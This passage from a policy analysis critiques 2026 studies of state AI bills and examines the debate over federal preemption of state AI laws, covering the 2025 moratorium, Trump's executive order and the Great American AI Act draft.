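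The March 2026 study tracked the outcomes of 386 bills as of October 20, 2025. Denford and colleagues report that 44 of 114 bills on "responsible governance" (38.6 percent) had passed, compared with 15.5 percent of bills on transparency and trust and an even lower share of bills protecting individuals. They suspect that governance bills do well because they mostly set up ordinary oversight of government, which both parties accept. They speculate that transparency bills stall because legislators cannot balance competing aims, and that technology companies slow bills down in rich Democratic states.

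These are reasonable guesses, but the study does not test them, and some could fit any result. For example, strong local industry is supposed to help bills pass by supplying expertise, and also to stall them by resisting regulation.

The claims about failed bills are especially weak. The authors write that richer and better-educated states have higher failure rates. Yet subtracting the bills that had passed or were still active leaves only 6 failures among the 114 governance bills, and fewer than 5% of the transparency bills. Income also doesn't appear in any of the three patterns they describe for avoiding failure.

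### Qualitative comparative analysis

Both 2026 studies use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method that looks for combinations of conditions that go together with an outcome across a modest number of cases. Here the cases are states and the conditions are facts such as high income or a Democratic governor. Researchers judge each combination by two numbers:

- Consistency is the share of the states with the combination that also have the outcome.
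- Coverage is the share of the states with the outcome that also have the combination.

In a hypothetical group of 20 states, 10 introduce many AI bills. Eight of the 20 are rich and have Democratic governors, and six of those eight introduce many AI bills. The combination of wealth and a Democratic governor therefore has a consistency of 6 out of 8, or 75 percent, and a coverage of 6 out of 10, or 60 percent.

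A condition can have high coverage and still explain nothing. If all 20 states have a university, then "has a university" covers 100 percent of the active states. But its consistency is only 50 percent, the same as the chance that a state picked at random is active.

Denford and colleagues say in both studies that they assessed their combinations by coverage, and neither study's text gives a consistency figure. The January study names many active states that are young and lean Democratic, but readers also need to know how many such states were inactive.

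In the January study, the authors also misuse the word "necessary". In QCA, a condition is necessary if the outcome hardly ever occurs without it. In the invented example, being rich with a Democratic governor is not necessary, because four other states are active without that combination. The authors call a condition necessary when it is only part of one of several combinations. They call a young population necessary, yet they list Massachusetts and Connecticut as active states that fit only the combination based on income and a Democratic governor. Both states lean Democratic, so they must miss the other combination because they lack a young population.

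### Problems with the data

The January study describes its data in one place as all AI bills from January 2023 to October 2025, and in another as bills from the 2025 session. The second description is almost certainly right. The tracker already held 260 bills from 2025 by June of that year, so the first description would leave only 125 for the rest of the period, but Turner Lee and Stewart counted nearly 700 bills in 2024 alone.

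The studies also have smaller problems. The January study counts Virginia as having a Republican governor in one result and a Democratic governor in another. In August 2025, Dawson and colleagues reported that most of the bills on sexual images had died in committee. The March study appears to put such bills in the group on protecting individuals, which has the highest share still "active", so some of the bills counted as active may have been dead.

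The totals also depend heavily on the date and the tracker. By October the tracker listed twice as many governance laws as it had listed AI laws of every kind in June. Governors may have signed bills over the summer, or the tracker may have been updated late. The figure of 22 laws was far too low for the year. The National Conference of State Legislatures, an association of the legislatures, counted more than 100 enacted measures in 2025.

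### How many of the bills matter

Frazier and Thierer treated the thousandth AI bill of 2025 as a warning. A common reply is that most of these bills are harmless or narrow, and the Brookings numbers partly support this. A third of the 260 bills in the August study dealt with sexual images or elections. Dawson and colleagues describe others, especially in smaller states, as symbolic or exploratory, such as bills that set up a task force.

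The bills that became law look milder still. If each bill in the March study belongs to only one group, at most 42 of the 272 bills outside governance became law, since no group had more than 15.5 percent of its bills enacted. The 44 governance laws were therefore more than half of all the laws passed. If the authors are right that these laws mainly organise the government's own work, most of the AI laws in the tracker cost private companies little.

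That condition may not hold, because the study does not list the 44 laws, and Dawson and colleagues also use the term "governance" for bills that place broad duties on developers. The reply also does not address the few laws that are neither harmless nor narrow. The studies count a task force and a law like Colorado's 2024 act equally, although the task force affects a handful of officials and the Colorado act would have affected most large employers in the state.

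Denford and colleagues plan to repeat their analysis with bills from the 2026 sessions. If they count bills the same way, Colorado's replacement law will count as another AI bill passed, even though it removed many of the duties in the act it replaced.

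## Whether Congress should override state AI laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a moratorium that would have suspended most state laws written for AI without putting federal rules in their place. The moratorium would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its AI Act, which the state replaced a year later.

### The moratorium and its defeat

The House text barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. An advocacy group quotes the wording with approval in Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*. The text made three main exceptions:

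- Laws that mainly removed obstacles to AI or made it easier to deploy.
- General laws, provided they treated AI the same way as other systems that do a comparable job.
- Provisions that carried a criminal penalty.

Ana, the job applicant in the Colorado example, would have kept the protection of the state's older discrimination law, because that law applies whether a person or a program turns her down. But the state could not have enforced the AI Act, so she would have lost her right to a notice, an explanation and an appeal.

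The moratorium was a ban on enforcing state AI laws, not on enacting them, as Turner Lee and Stewart describe it. A ban on enforcement is worse for the states because it also covers laws already passed. Turner Lee and Stewart also mistake the bill's definition of an automated decision system for its definition of AI. The definition of an automated decision system was broad enough to include any score based on statistics or data analytics that materially influenced a human decision, so an ordinary credit-scoring formula could have counted.

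Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but is reserved for measures that affect federal money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband funds. In late June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses, as long as those laws did not unduly burden AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and proposed removing the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

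Turner Lee told Congress that this result indicated broad support for state regulation. The margin exaggerates that support, because backers of the moratorium, including Cruz, also voted to strike it once the deal had collapsed. A photograph published with Levy (2026), *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, shows Cruz next to Trump that December as the president displayed his signed order against state AI laws.

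### The Brookings case against the moratorium

Turner Lee and Stewart write that Congress "should lead on setting national standards", and Turner Lee testified that responsible AI requires some national governance, including federal action on data privacy and consumer protection. But they object to Congress removing state protections before it has written its own.

That gap would matter less if federal agencies enforced older laws vigorously, but Turner Lee doubts that they will. Under President Biden, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from explaining a credit denial. Congress has since cut the bureau's funding. Turner Lee's evidence on the agencies is mixed, though, because the Federal Trade Commission, which she also mentions, opened an inquiry into AI companions six days before she testified.

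State attorneys general of both parties were already acting. A Republican reached the Texas settlement over medical AI, and a Democrat reached the Massachusetts one over student loans. Turner Lee told the subcommittee that the Texas settlement held hospitals accountable, but it was with an AI company, as her earlier article with Stewart says. In August 2025, more than 40 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would use existing laws against chatbots that exploit children.

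Turner Lee also calls the states "laboratories of democracy". Utah is a good example. It passed an AI law in 2024, and a year later it narrowed the law's disclosure rule and extended the law to 2027. Colorado is a weaker example because its act never took effect, and legislators in four other states introduced bills modelled on it before anyone could see how it worked. Other states could learn from the act how businesses and governors react to such a law, but not whether it reduces discrimination.

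### The case for preemption

Supporters of preemption see AI as a national market that states are regulating piecemeal. Frazier and Thierer counted almost eight new AI bills a day in early 2025 and warned that "parochial" rules could undermine American innovation. At the hearing where Turner Lee testified, the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, called for a ten-year pause on state AI regulation, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation* (2025).

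Supporters of preemption worry most about small firms. Trump's executive order states that fifty regulatory regimes make compliance harder "particularly for start-ups", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*. A start-up may have to pay for legal advice before it has any customers, while a large company can spread that cost over millions of them.

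Another argument for overriding state laws is that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, and companies sell AI tools across state lines. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, an industry group, called the federal government "the appropriate regulator" in Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025). The commerce power is a good reason why Congress may act, but it does not show that states must stay out until Congress does. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the pork sold there came from other states.

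Thierer's preferred precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access or online sales for three years. Thierer credits it with helping digital business grow, according to R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*. The act covered new taxes and left consumer protection alone, making it much narrower than the moratorium, which would have suspended existing safeguards for ten years. As a more modest option, Thierer suggested that Congress could preempt particular state rules that unduly burden interstate commerce in AI.

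### Whether general laws would have been enough

Turner Lee and Stewart warn that blanket preemption "would halt oversight on privacy and civil rights". Supporters of the moratorium replied in R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that general privacy and cybersecurity rules would have stayed in force.

The supporters are mostly right about this, and the Brookings scholars' own examples help show it. The Texas and Massachusetts settlements relied on general law, as did the attorneys general's warning about chatbots and New Jersey's guidance that its discrimination law covers decisions by both people and machines. The House text would probably have allowed all of these, so "halt" is too strong a word.

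The moratorium would still have made violations harder to find. Ana cannot challenge a biased program if nobody tells her that it scored her application. New York City requires employers to audit their screening tools because applicants cannot see everyone else's results. Several state privacy laws also let people opt out of automated profiling, a right the states probably could not have enforced under the moratorium. The R Street contributors considered that a benefit, describing new rules on automated decisions as "backdoor AI regulation".

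The exception for general laws would also have led to lawsuits. If an attorney general demanded a bias test of a lender's software, the lender could argue that the demand imposed a special rule on AI, even if the underlying law applied to everyone. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) acknowledges a debate over the moratorium's scope but thinks it would have blocked virtually any state rule that regulated AI.

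### The cost of the patchwork

SB 53, both Colorado laws and New York City's hiring law do not require companies to get approval, although Trump complained that companies cannot be expected to get "50 Approvals". The publication AI Frontiers, which opposed the moratorium, said it knew of no two state AI laws where a company clearly could not obey both, but it accepted that the burdens add up, especially for smaller firms.

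The cost of complying with several states' laws depends on whether the same work satisfies all of them. Suppose a vendor sells hiring software in ten states that each require a yearly audit costing $40,000. If every state accepts the same audit, the vendor pays $40,000. If each requires its own version, the vendor pays $400,000. That is 20 percent of revenue for a vendor with sales of $2 million, but 0.02 percent for one with sales of $2 billion. States could prevent much of this cost by accepting one another's audits, without weakening their standards.

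This example is invented, and good measurements of what state AI laws cost are hard to find. The closest comparison is privacy law. *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, criticises Trump's order but concedes that differing state privacy laws are expensive. AI laws could become as costly if many states pass broad rules on hiring and lending. So far few have, and SB 53 covers only developers of models so large that few start-ups could afford to train one, so the start-up argument is more about future costs than current ones.

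Turner Lee and Stewart concede that if states keep legislating, national standards adopted later could create uncertainty for companies, consumers and attorneys general. Companies will have built their systems around state rules that Congress then changes. This is an argument for passing a federal AI law early, but not for banning state AI laws without a federal law to replace them.

### California as the national rulemaker

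Alikhani and Kane, writing for Brookings about SB 53, see California's influence beyond its borders as an advantage. A frontier developer is unlikely to write one safety framework for Californians and another for everyone else, so a state law can improve practices nationwide while Congress is deadlocked.

In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, Frazier (2025) regards the same influence as undemocratic, writing that each day of inaction is like "delegating AI governance to Sacramento" and subjects 300 million Americans to laws they never consented to.

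Frazier's objection is much stronger against a law like SB 1047 than against SB 53. SB 53 mainly makes companies publish documents, and people in other states lose nothing when they do. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, which could have kept a product from people in the other 49 states, whose voters had no say in the law.

California's dominance also weakens other arguments on both sides. If companies follow California's rules everywhere, they do not face fifty different regimes for frontier models. But the states are not running many separate experiments either, which undercuts Turner Lee's point about states as laboratories. This applies less to hiring and lending laws, because a company can more easily adjust a notice or an appeal for each state.

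### The executive order and the White House framework

After failing to get Congress to override state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The Justice Department launched the task force on January 9, 2026, according to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*.

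The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that the order itself displaced no state law, since a president cannot do that without authority from Congress. The order also asked White House advisers to draft a proposed federal law that would preempt state ones. The proposal was supposed to leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI, but these exceptions did not bind the task force.

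Turner Lee had already criticised using money as leverage. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 suggested withholding AI funds from states with "burdensome" rules, and she warned that such a vague word could discourage states from protecting consumers. Levy reported in June 2026 that states were increasingly regulating AI, but with narrower bills than before. The order may be part of the reason, though governors had been vetoing broad bills since 2024. The order may have mattered more in Republican states. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes direct political pressure on the president's allies in Florida and Utah.

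The White House published its framework for federal legislation in March 2026. Like the order, it could not preempt state laws unless Congress turned it into law. Blackburn, whose amendment had ended the moratorium, released her own bill covering consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that combines preemption with federal duties. They argued that a policy for such a transformative technology would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

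| | House moratorium, 2025 | Cruz-Blackburn deal, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the ban | Ten years | Five years | Three years |
| State laws affected | Most laws written for AI | Most laws written for AI, with more exceptions | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models |
| How it would bind states | Directly | As a condition on broadband money | Directly |
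| New federal duties for AI developers | None | None | Transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection, independent verification |

The wording on development comes from eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, and the list of duties comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The draft concentrates on frontier models, which Turner Lee had given little attention in 2025. In her testimony, she cited researchers who doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities, would arrive soon or at all. She also cited a survey in which more than three quarters of respondents thought current methods were unlikely to produce AGI. She concluded that lawmakers should not neglect the harms of systems already in use.

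That conclusion still holds, but the scepticism about AGI quickly became outdated as AI advanced. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose cyber abilities Bullock (2026) calls unprecedented in *Congress Should Do Something*. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate afterwards, especially among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. Turner Lee did acknowledge that frontier labs might introduce greater or unique risks as their systems became more autonomous.

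The draft addresses much of the Brookings objection. It would replace state rules on frontier models with federal ones but largely leave consumer uses of AI to the states, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. New York City's audits and Ana's rights under Colorado's law would probably survive. SB 53 would be much more likely to be overridden, because it imposes duties on frontier model developers.

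Many cases lie between these. Colorado's 2024 act required vendors to document their training data and their tests for bias. A court could treat a duty like that as regulating development, although its purpose was to protect job applicants and borrowers. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that state leaders fear losing their power to limit AI's harms. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks that, as written, it is worse than no law because it preempts too much.

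A narrower clause would leave two of Turner Lee's concerns unresolved. Federal duties on frontier developers would not provide the privacy and consumer protection laws she asked for, and federal officials would need the money and independence to enforce those duties.

The draft also does little for the start-ups that supporters of preemption often cite. It would remove state laws on frontier models, but only a few states have such laws, and they mostly apply to very large companies. A small firm selling hiring software in ten states would still face ten sets of rules. Industry, civil society and labour groups all raised objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

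### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want heavy regulation but points out that Trump can veto it. Londono hopes this will produce a light federal law.

A repeat of the 2025 moratorium now looks very unlikely, since Democrats could block it in either house. But if they passed strict federal rules that left state laws alone, they would need two thirds of both houses to override a veto. The most likely federal law is therefore a trade like the June draft, in which Democrats get duties on developers and Republicans get some preemption. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued before the elections that preemption would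 require a bipartisan compromise.

Such a compromise would still have to settle how much state law to displace. In early December, a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about preemption, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed by early January will lapse.
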